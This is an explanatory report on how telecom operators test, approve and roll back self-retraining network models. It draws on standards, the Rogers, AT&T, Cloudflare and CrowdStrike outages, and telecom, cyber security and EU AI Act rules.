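The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a machine learning sandbox in its Recommendation Y.3172 (2019). In this isolated environment, an operator can train and test models and evaluate their effects before they reach the live network. The sandbox can use simulated networks as well as data from live ones. ITU Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.

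The sandbox serves the same purpose as the optional emulation step in 3GPP's standard. If an operator uses it to replay recorded traffic for a load balancer, the phones in the recording do not respond to new offsets. The sandbox therefore has to model their response, and the accuracy of the test depends on that model.

ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051, 2025) is a technical report, so it informs operators without setting requirements. It notes that telecom systems count as critical infrastructure and that a separate test bed "may be required" for training and evaluating any new model. Models that train separately from live use can be fully evaluated there. For models that learn online, evaluation continues both inside and outside the test environment, so part of the testing happens in the live network.

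Poisoning, one of the threats the report defines, is particularly relevant to self-updating models. The attacker manipulates the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. A model that retrains weekly is exposed to this risk every week, rather than only once like a fixed model. For example, an attacker with many devices could create false congestion in one cell until the load balancer learned to avoid that cell. If the test data came from the same weeks as the training data, the poisoned version might pass with a high score. A sandbox protects better against this if the operator keeps some test data from a separate, trusted source.

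The ETSI report also considers models that the network sends to phones. Sending them over the signalling channel would protect them against tampering and keep distribution under the operator's control, but large models could interfere with the signalling that phones need to connect. A rollback would require a second transfer to every phone that had not kept the old version.

Testing is harder still when the model comes from another company. In *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) warn that retraining makes testing more complex. They recommend black-box tests, which judge a model by its outputs without access to its internal workings. Two of the three companies behind the report, Keysight and VIAVI, sell test equipment and so have an interest in more testing. The O-RAN Alliance's research group published the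 report with a notice that it does not represent the Alliance's views.

Their worked example, based on simulated city traffic, shows what such tests can miss. The model's accuracy rose on its training data but not on the validation data, which an ordinary gate would have caught. They then mirrored the traffic images to imitate drift. They had no correct answers for the mirrored images, so they could measure only the model's confidence scores, which can be high even when its answers are wrong. An operator testing a new version on conditions that have only just appeared will often lack correct answers too.

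### Autonomy levels

TM Forum, a telecom industry association, grades network automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Operators and vendors use the scale to set targets and describe their progress.

| Level | Who does the work | What this implies for approving actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People take every action |
| 1, assisted | Software helps carry out tasks | People decide |
| 2, partial | Software carries out tasks and helps monitor the network | People decide |
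| 3, conditional | Software also monitors, and shares analysis and decisions with people | People approve some actions |
| 4, high | Software analyses and decides in selected situations; people help set the goals | People mostly approve goals and policies |
| 5, full | Software does everything in every situation | No routine approval |

The levels describe who runs the network, not who releases the models. An engineer might still approve every new model version in a level 4 network, while models in a level 2 network might retrain without review. Level 5 leaves little room for a person in either role. At level 4, approving an update may be the last regular point at which a person examines what the software will do, so an operator moving up to that level has more reason to keep the approval step.

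Operators that claim to have reached level 4 also need to say which tasks the claim covers, because a network can reach level 4 in energy saving and still depend on engineers for fault repair. A "self-optimising" network doesn't necessarily contain a self-updating model, because a model with fixed parameters can adjust thousands of offsets a day as traffic changes.

### Evidence from live networks

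Evidence on what operators do is much weaker than the evidence on specifications. Bensalem and colleagues state that operators update models by hand or by simple rules, but they cite no survey, interview or operator document. Their claim may well be true. If so, people currently approve many updates by default because nobody has automated the process, but this would not show that they run adequate tests or keep old versions.

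In *BeGREEN Intelligent Plane for AI-driven Energy Efficient O-RAN management* (2026), an rApp triggers retraining when monitoring data indicate that it is needed, and one use is switching cells on and off to save energy. Applications at several controllers could report on the same model, so poor results in one area could lead to a new version for all of them. BeGREEN is a research platform. Like the designs described above, it shows what is technically possible, but not which functions retrain automatically in a commercial network, who approves the new versions or how often an operator has withdrawn one.

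An operator or vendor could answer these questions for its own network by choosing one function, such as load balancing, and publishing how often its model retrains, which tests a version must pass, who can stop a release, and when an old version was last restored. Statements about autonomy levels or energy savings do not provide this information. Telecom regulators could also ask for it, particularly after an outage.

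## Telecom law and the Rogers and AT&T outages

Standards such as 3GPP's bind a vendor only through its contracts, so a legal duty to approve, test or reverse a new model version must come from other sources, mainly telecom law. Most of that law covers outages and network changes in general.

The 2022 Rogers outage in Canada and the 2024 AT&T outage in the United States show how general change control can fail. Both began with ordinary configuration changes by employees, and neither involved a self-updating network model. But the failures were in approval, testing and rollback, which an operator would also use to control a retrained model.

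### Rogers, July 2022

In the summer of 2022, Rogers was upgrading the core network that carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. The first five of the seven phases went smoothly. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecom regulator (the CRTC), traces the outage to the sixth. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff deleted a filter from a group of routers to tidy up their configuration. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed to the core routers. Routing information tells equipment where to send data, and without the filter, the routers sent far more of it than the core routers could process. Equipment in the core began to fail within two minutes, and soon Rogers had no working mobile or fixed-line service anywhere in Canada.

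The Rogers outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers, including hospitals, government offices and the payment network Interac. Many people could not reach 911, partly because Rogers' radio masts were still working, so their phones stayed connected to those masts instead of searching for another operator's network.

Rogers had deleted the filter without the checks that might have caught the error. It had rated the upgrade as high risk at the start and later changes as medium. An algorithm that gave weight to earlier successes then rated the sixth-phase change as low risk, so it did not require lab tests, extra scrutiny or approval from more senior staff. Xona Partners concluded that this went against industry norms, which call for lab testing before changing such a filter in a live network. The public version of the review does not suggest that the algorithm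 used machine learning.

Five successful phases are weak evidence that a sixth will be safe. Even if every phase carried the same risk, five successes would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate per phase was below about 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%. The phases also differed from one another, so success in one was a poor guide to the next.

An operator could make the same mistake with a self-updating model by relaxing its review after a run of good releases. A year of weekly versions without a serious failure gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of versions are bad. It offers even less assurance if the next version trains on unusual data, such as a week of flooding. Rating each release by the damage it could do would be safer, because a good record does not reduce that damage. The rating could consider how many cells the model controls and whether it can affect emergency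 calls.

Rogers has replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have rated the deletion high risk and sent it for stricter audit and approval, but cautioned that an algorithm this complex can be judged only once it is in use.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Its engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the failed core, and many staff had only Rogers phones. Rogers had to send technicians to its sites, along with SIM cards from other operators. Engineers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so it was hard to decide which to reverse. They first concentrated on the routers that had crashed instead of those that had flooded them. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on either group of routers, though Xona Partners was unsure whether it would have helped.

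Retrained models could make such a search harder. The operator in the earlier example, which retrains 2,000 models weekly, might release all the new versions on the same night. If software released them without opening a change ticket, which engineers consult after a failure, nobody would think to check them. Operators could spread the releases over the week and log each one alongside other network changes.

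Xona Partners also advised Rogers to keep auditing its automation tools so that errors in the tools or poor data do not cause future outages. The review notes that AI in telecom networks raises questions about the integrity of training data, but makes no specific recommendation about retraining. In a letter to Rogers, the CRTC (2024) accepted that the company had addressed the cause of the outage.

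### AT&T, February 2024

AT&T's procedures required peer review of new network equipment before installation. At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an employee installed a misconfigured component in the live network without that review. The error spread to other equipment, and three minutes later an automatic protection mode disconnected every device. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (FCC, 2024), the US telecom regulator's report, found that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 calls to 911 centres failed, and police, fire and ambulance crews using FirstNet, AT&T's dedicated service, lost their connections.

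The missing peer review was one of several failures. AT&T's lab tests had not revealed the error or its likely effects, and any tests after installation were inadequate. The FCC also found that AT&T lacked sufficient controls to prevent anyone from loading an unapproved change. One employee had made the error and another had loaded it, but the second employee's involvement did not amount to a review.

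AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance work from starting until someone confirms that the required peer reviews are complete. The equivalent for a self-updating model would be software that blocks any version from loading without a recorded approval. 3GPP's standard allows this but doesn't require it.

AT&T took close to two hours to reverse the change, but at least 12 hours to restore full service. When the network came back, all the disconnected phones tried to register at the same time and overwhelmed the registration systems. Rogers had avoided this problem in 2022 by readmitting phones gradually, which it had learned to do from its outage the year before. Rolling back a load-balancing model in every cell at once could also suddenly move many phones, so operators may need to roll it back in stages.

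In August 2023, a contractor's technician accidentally disabled part of AT&T's network during testing, causing a smaller outage in which more than 400 emergency calls failed over 74 minutes. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the FCC found the testing was not part of planned maintenance, so it did not go through the stringent technical review that planned work would have received. Retraining started by the software itself would also fall outside planned maintenance unless the operator scheduled it.

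### What the law requires

The main duties covered here come from the UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and its 2022 regulations, the EU's NIS2 Directive on cyber security, and US rules on outage reporting and 911 reliability. India has a voluntary fairness standard for AI.

| Rule | Approval, testing and rollback | Does it cover a change of model parameters? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
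| UK security regulations | A second person approves significant or manual changes to critical functions; regular security tests; copies of information needed for recovery | Yes, if the change is significant; unclear for small retrainings | Ofcom, the telecom regulator |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Secure maintenance, backups and recovery; no explicit approval of each change | Probably, as part of general risk management | National authorities |
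| US outage reporting | None; operators report afterwards | Yes, if it causes a large enough outage | FCC |
| US 911 reliability rules | Reasonable measures for physical diversity, operational integrity and monitoring | Possibly, if the model helps route or deliver 911 calls for a covered company | FCC, using a company officer's certification |
| India's AI fairness standard | Tests for bias | No duty to retest, because the standard is voluntary | The developer or an outside tester |

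### United States: outage reports and emergency calls

US mobile operators must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user minutes, or 30,000 users for half an hour. They have two hours from discovering it to notify the FCC, 72 hours to file an initial report and 30 days to file a final one. Separate reporting criteria apply to outages that could affect a 911 centre. The duty depends on the effect on users, so an outage caused by a bad model version would count. A version that dropped slightly more calls than its predecessor might run for several months without ever crossing the threshold. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn how many outages began with a retrained model.

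The FCC rewrote its 911 reliability rules in June 2026. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) applies them to companies whose services are essential to routing and delivering emergency calls. They do not cover a mobile operator that only originates the calls while another company delivers them. That operator's load-balancing model would be outside the rules, even though a bad version could stop a caller from getting through.

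Covered companies must take reasonable measures to ensure physical diversity (independent routes, so that one failure does not cut off calls), operational integrity and network monitoring. Under the new rules, networks based on internet technology can achieve physical diversity partly by distributing calls among several processing sites. A self-updating model could distribute these calls. The benchmark concerns whether calls can reach another site if one fails, but a retrained model could send calls to the wrong site while all the backup routes still worked.

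A corporate officer must certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The new rules replace annual certification with an initial filing, which the company updates only after a material change in its network or reliability practices. A company might report the introduction of a self-updating model as a material change but treat each weekly retraining as routine. The FCC would then learn about later versions only if it used its power to request documents.

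The FCC's clearest guidance on change control is advisory. Nine months after the AT&T outage, it issued a notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), reminding operators of practices that the industry already recommends. These include considering lab tests before first use, checking complex changes before and after they go live, and having a documented plan to reverse them. The FCC also warned that missing peer or management reviews had contributed to recent outages. All the listed practices had existed for almost a decade or longer, and the FCC believed that following them would probably have prevented the AT&T outage or reduced its effects. It still only encouraged operators to adopt them "where appropriate".

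Enforcement has concentrated on emergency calls. The FCC's *AT&T Enterprises, LLC* (2024) settled the case over whether AT&T had failed to deliver 911 calls and promptly notify 911 centres during the August 2023 outage. The skipped technical review helps explain the outage, but it was not the alleged violation. The FCC also referred the February 2024 outage to its enforcement staff for possible violations of the outage-reporting and 911 rules. An operator that released a bad model version could face a similar case if emergency calls failed.

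Canadian rules were even weaker in 2022. Xona Partners found that Rogers was not required to tell the companies that run 911 networks about its outage, and Rogers took almost four hours to do so. In 2023 the CRTC began requiring carriers, on an interim basis, to notify it within two hours of becoming aware of a major outage.

### United Kingdom: one person proposes, another approves

The UK rules come closer to requiring approval of a model update. The 2021 Act requires operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify, reduce the risk of and prepare for "security compromises". The term includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network, whether or not it is an attack. A retrained load balancer that cut off calls would count as one.

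The 2022 regulations also require one authorised person to propose any "significant or manual" change to a security critical function and another to approve it before it happens. A function is security critical if its operation is likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a material part of it. A load balancer that sets offsets across a large city could be security critical, though one for a single village probably isn't.

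The regulations' testing rule is less useful for model updates. It requires operators to test their networks at appropriate intervals, using techniques that an attacker might use. Such a test might reveal that someone could poison a model's training data, but it would not show whether a new version handles emergency congestion as well as the previous one. The recovery rule is more helpful because it requires operators to keep copies of the information needed to maintain normal operation. This could reasonably include old model parameters, though the regulations don't mention them.

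A 2022 code of practice gives larger operators more detailed guidance. The code is not binding in itself, but Ofcom takes it into account and can require operators to explain why they have not followed it. Ofcom can also assess operators' compliance and fine them up to 10% of relevant turnover. One measure in the code links administrators' access to a ticket for a specific purpose, which suits an engineer logging in to make a change better than software that retrains a model every night.

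### European Union and India

The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, replaced the EU's earlier security rules for telecom operators and takes effect through national laws. Operators must manage risks to their networks with measures that include secure maintenance, backups and disaster recovery. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures, which amounts to approving a policy rather than each change. National authorities can inspect larger operators and order security audits.

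A 2024 EU regulation that implements NIS2 contains a more explicit change-control rule. It requires companies to document changes to software, hardware and configuration and, depending on the risk, to test them before use. A retrained model would fit that wording fairly well. But the regulation covers cloud, data centre, domain name and certain other digital providers, not telecom networks as such. An operator that also sells cloud services could therefore have a clear duty to test changes in its cloud business but only a general duty to manage risk in its mobile network. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI used as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

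In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary fairness standard that explains how to assess the risk of bias in an AI system, choose measures and thresholds, and test against them. A good result applies only to the version tested, and the standard does not require operators to repeat the test after retraining. Fairness tests would also miss many dangerous faults, such as a load balancer that fails every user equally in an emergency. India's binding telecom cyber security rules of 2024 require operators to report security incidents within six hours, but it is less clear whether a faulty model update counts as one if no attacker is involved.

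### Is a retrained model a change to the network?

General change control arguably already covers models. An engineer who raises a cell's offset by hand changes the network's configuration, and phones respond the same way if new model parameters lead to that offset. The UK regulations' wording also implies that a significant change needs approval even if nobody makes it by hand, since they could otherwise have covered only manual changes.

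The procedures are harder to apply to self-updating models. The UK approval rule requires a person to propose the change, and much of the FCC's recommended practice is designed for maintenance work that engineers plan and document. If software starts the retraining, there may be no proposer, ticket or maintenance window. The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages, in which software distributed faulty updates automatically, are closer to this situation than those at Rogers and AT&T. An operator could also argue that it changed the network once, when it installed the model, and that retraining is part of the model's normal operation. The UK rule's placement among measures against unauthorised access gives this argument some support. Requiring a second person's approval helps protect against a rogue employee or a stolen password, and a scheduled retraining involves neither.

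That argument is weak for a model that controls hundreds of cells, because a bad version could do as much harm as a bad configuration change. It is more convincing for a small update to a forecast that engineers use only for planning. In cases between these two, the operator in practice decides which new versions count as significant, and it has an incentive to count few because each one needs a reviewer. A series of small retrainings could also add up to a large change without any single version seeming significant.

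An operator might try to solve this with a pre-authorised change plan, proposed by one person and approved by another. The UK regulations do not expressly provide for standing approval, so the operator would be relying on its own interpretation. Ofcom could remove much of the doubt by stating whether a new set of parameters counts as a change, how to judge whether that change is significant, and whether approval of a plan is enough.

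## Automatic updates without staged release: Cloudflare and CrowdStrike

At Rogers and AT&T, employees loaded the faulty changes by hand. At Cloudflare in November 2025 and CrowdStrike in July 2024, software automatically distributed a faulty file worldwide, through a channel that had delivered many harmless ones. Both companies released their software in stages but sent out data all at once. Neither file contained a learned model's parameters, but a retrained model usually arrives as data too.

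### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up delivery and blocks attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and website owners can block requests based on that score. A configuration file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new copy of this file, and software sent it to every machine in the network so that the company could react quickly to new bots.

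At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on that database. As Cloudflare (2025) explained in a post-mortem the same day, the change made a second, underlying set of tables visible to the query. The query did not specify which set to read, so it returned duplicate features and the file grew. The software that routes traffic reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

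The published figures don't fully explain the crash. The model used about 60 features, and Cloudflare says the file doubled or more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the list more than tripled or it started with more than 60 features.

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. The network recovered and failed again as the files alternated, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. The gradual database update did not limit the damage, because every bad file still went to the whole network.

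| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customer traffic |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass the failing software for two services, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
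| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Diagnosis therefore took just over two hours from the first errors, and restoring a good file took most of another hour. Cloudflare's accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The post-mortem gives the start as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's recovery plan from the following month, gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes, but the timeline shows that most traffic took three hours to recover.

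Cloudflare's engineers had to stop the software from generating new files before they restored the old one, because another bad file could have replaced it within five minutes. Similarly, if an operator restores last week's version of a self-updating load balancer but leaves automatic retraining on, the software may train the same fault into the next version.

### Why an input file matters for retraining

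Cloudflare's post-mortem says the November change altered the list of features that the Bot Management model takes as input, and describes no change to the model's learned parameters. *Code Orange*, which is less detailed, calls it "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier", which could suggest that software had retrained the model.

New parameters also reach live machines as a file, and that file can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. A validation gate that only scores the new version on stored data would miss a file that is too large for the software in the field. The gate also has to load the file on the same equipment, with the same limits, as in the field.

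During the outage, Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its traffic software. The older version did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors. This failure is closer to what a badly retrained model would do than a crash is. A monitor that counts crashes or error pages would miss it, as it would miss a load balancer that kept running but sent phones to the wrong cells.

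People could not realistically have reviewed every file, because there was a new one every five minutes. At 15 minutes per review, the 288 files produced each day would have taken 72 hours to review. An automatic check could have counted the features in each file and compared the total with the previous file's. A person could have approved that check once and then reviewed only the files that failed it.

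### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that customers install on their computers. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Falcon's machine learning models come with new versions of the sensor. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out content files with patterns for recognising new methods of attack. Its engineers write these patterns themselves, so the faulty file involved no machine learning.

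In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch went unnoticed because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in all 12 automated test cases and in every such pattern released before July. The sensor therefore never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern with a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic gate had passed the file because it was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values.

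CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists a stress test in March, trust in the automatic gate, and the success of earlier releases as the grounds for releasing the file. Four earlier patterns had worked as expected, but more successes would have added no reassurance if all the patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field.

New sensor software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files skipped these stages because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and wanted to respond to new attacks quickly. A hospital that had chosen to stay two versions behind would still have received the content file along with everyone else.

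CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of those devices and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

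Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those that had. The sensor loads early in start-up, so an affected computer often crashed again before it could download a corrected file. Some recovered after repeated restarts, and administrators could repair many cloud servers remotely. For many other machines, someone had to go to the device, start it in recovery mode and delete the file, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update.

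Cloudflare could restore its file centrally because it still controlled its own machines. A mobile operator could do the same if a bad model only set poor offsets. If the model stopped a base station from starting, the station would have to roll back by itself. It would need a stored copy of the previous version and a way to return to it after a failed start.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs when it builds the sensor, and tests every new pattern instead of only the first of its type. It also releases content in stages, waits after each stage, and rolls the content back if problems appear. Customers can decide where and when to install content updates, although those who delay will be slower to detect new attacks. CrowdStrike published both reports within three weeks of the outage, before a later incident could have tested the new safeguards.

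Cloudflare planned to release configuration changes the way it already released software, first to its employees and then to growing shares of its customers, with automatic reversal if something went wrong. It had two more outages before it finished making this change.

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had existed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that the bug affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. An operator could make a similar mistake by staging a new model carefully and then adjusting a threshold in every cell at once because the adjustment seems minor.

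The outage of 20 February 2026 arose from the safety programme. Engineers had written an automated task to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses from the network. Because of a bug, the task treated every block as due for removal. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Most customers were spared because the task worked through the blocks gradually, but Cloudflare's planned fast rollback was not yet in use. The report gives the outage's duration as six hours and seven minutes, although its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less.

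Hochstein (2026) observes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that the engineers were trying to make changes less risky when they ran into an undiscovered bug in the automation. Their tests covered the steps a customer would take, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. Operators who automate retraining need to test the software that selects data, starts training and loads new versions, as well as the models it produces.

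In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. Most internal configuration changes now spread gradually, and software reverses those that cause problems. More than 200 employees rehearsed emergency procedures in April. If a machine cannot read a new bot-detection file, it keeps the old one, and if it has no old one, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare expects these changes to limit a repeat of the November failure to a small percentage of traffic. The December and February outages did not test that prediction, because both came before the work was complete. Keeping the old file also helps only when the new one is unreadable, so monitoring has to catch a readable file that produces bad scores.

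The monitoring has since become more important, because the bot model now updates itself. Between 2019 and 2025 Cloudflare released nine numbered versions. In *Machine Learning models*, a guide for customers, Cloudflare promises notice before a new version becomes the default. Business customers can turn automatic updates off, but Cloudflare warns that it does not maintain old versions. On 31 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026), the company launched an engine that trains continuously on live traffic.

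In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope writes that new parameters now "roll out across the network on their own". Each new version first runs in shadow mode, scoring live traffic alongside the current version without affecting visitors, and does not go live if it would score real people worse. Pope mentions no human approver. Cloudflare already used shadow mode when it released numbered versions, but Cloudflare's *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots* describes staff comparing models with the previous version and then deciding which to deploy.

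Shadow mode suits bot detection because a model can score a request without changing it. An operator would learn less from running a load balancer in shadow mode, because phones would not respond to the shadow model's offsets.

### Whether the law required staged release or rollback

The most relevant rule is the EU's implementing regulation 2024/2690, which applies NIS2 to cloud and other digital providers. It also covers content delivery networks such as Cloudflare's, and managed security services, whose providers handle cyber security for customers. The European Commission adopted the regulation in October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage and 13 months before Cloudflare's.

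Under the regulation, companies must document all changes, including emergency changes, and test them depending on their own risk assessment. If an emergency prevents a company from following its procedures, the company must record the result and the reason. Companies must also keep backups, including of configuration data, and regularly test that they can restore them. The regulation does not expressly require staged release or a way to reverse each change, and it sets no deadline for a rollback.

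These rules cover the change to Cloudflare's database permissions, but how they apply to the feature file is less clear. If each new file counts as a configuration change, the company had to document and assess 288 changes a day, which only software could do. If generating the file counts as normal operation, the duty applied when Cloudflare built or altered the system that generates it. The UK's telecom regulations are equally unclear about retrained parameters. Because testing depends on the company's own risk assessment, a provider could also avoid testing such files by rating them low risk, much as Rogers' algorithm did with its filter change.

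The regulation has clearer rules on reporting. A content delivery network must report an incident if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report one if the service is restricted for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. The November outage lasted long enough to be reportable. The December outage was too short for either test, though a large enough financial loss could still have made it reportable.

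A duty to test might have changed little for CrowdStrike even if the regulation had been in force, because the company had tested the new type of pattern and the file had passed its automatic check. Staged release would have limited the damage, but the regulation lets the provider decide whether to use it. The regulation also mainly concerns the provider's own systems, so it may not cover a file that crashes a customer's computer.

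The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires manufacturers of digital products to supply security updates without delay. Where updates install automatically, manufacturers must let users opt out or postpone them. The Act does not require manufacturers to release updates in stages, and it is unclear whether a file of attack patterns counts as a security update.

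The United States has no general law that requires staged release or rollback, so much of the legal pressure comes from lawsuits. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights after the CrowdStrike outage, sued the company in Georgia. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue a gross negligence claim, based partly on the allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the fault. Such claims give vendors a reason to test each update on a real machine before releasing it, but they do not establish how many stages a release needs or how long each should last.

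## The EU AI Act: changes planned in advance and changes that need a new assessment

Telecom and cyber security laws leave it unclear whether a retrained model counts as a change. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk and that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance can go ahead, while an unplanned change may need a new assessment. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so an operator that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

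These rules do not bind infrastructure operators yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 amending the Act, postponed them for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, many of the models in a phone network will probably fall outside the rules.

### Which network models are high-risk

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Running in a phone network therefore does not by itself make a model high-risk.

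The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

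The latest guidance on classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, seven weeks before the date of the Omnibus. In the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

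The draft's test for infrastructure is narrower than the Omnibus definition. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the deployer must be an organisation that its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. The operator does not have to tell its vendor about the designation and can instead require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

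A load balancer is probably not high-risk, because the draft lists network optimisation and predicting network load as uses outside the category. One could argue for including it because a bad version could crowd a cell until emergency calls failed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, points out that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component even if it seems unrelated to safety. But a poor offset leads to a failed emergency call only indirectly, and the phone may be able to use another cell or another operator's network.

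An energy-saving function that switches cells off at night is also a form of optimisation, but the case for treating it as high-risk is somewhat stronger because it could switch off the only cell that covers a village. An operator could weaken that case by adding a separate fixed rule that always keeps the last cell on. The draft treats a predictive maintenance model for gas pipelines as not high-risk where existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

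A model that decides which site or emergency centre receives a 112 call is the most likely of the three to be high-risk, because a caller could die if it fails, and that fits the Omnibus definition. The draft's test might exclude the model, since a misrouted call does no physical damage to the network and McCann FitzGerald's summary has no example of this kind, but the Omnibus definition is binding. If the model also classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, it is high-risk under a different entry, point 5 of Annex III, whether or not it is a safety component.

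The Act has a second route to high-risk status, for AI in regulated products that need an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus limits this route for radio equipment. AI in a base station does not become high-risk by this route if the base station needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Water supply is a clearer case because the draft lists an AI system used as a pressure sensor in water monitoring as high-risk. It also lists a model that monitors a power grid's stability by looking for anomalies in its data. In digital infrastructure, the European Commission's example is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Operators still have their general duties under telecom law and NIS2 for network models outside the high-risk category.

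### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

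Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. This is a pre-authorised change plan, similar to the one that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, can approve.

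The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This fits online learning well, but less clearly fits scheduled retraining, which produces a separate version. The question may matter little, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider planned in the first assessment.

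The recital and the article also differ on unplanned changes. Under the recital, a new assessment is appropriate if a change "may affect" compliance, but under Article 3(23) the change must actually affect it. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Under the article's wording, a provider has to find out whether an unplanned retraining has affected compliance, which it can hardly do without testing the new version. The provider also needs a test to show that a planned retraining has stayed within the plan. The Act therefore implies a validation gate for each version, although no article expressly requires one or sets a pass mark.

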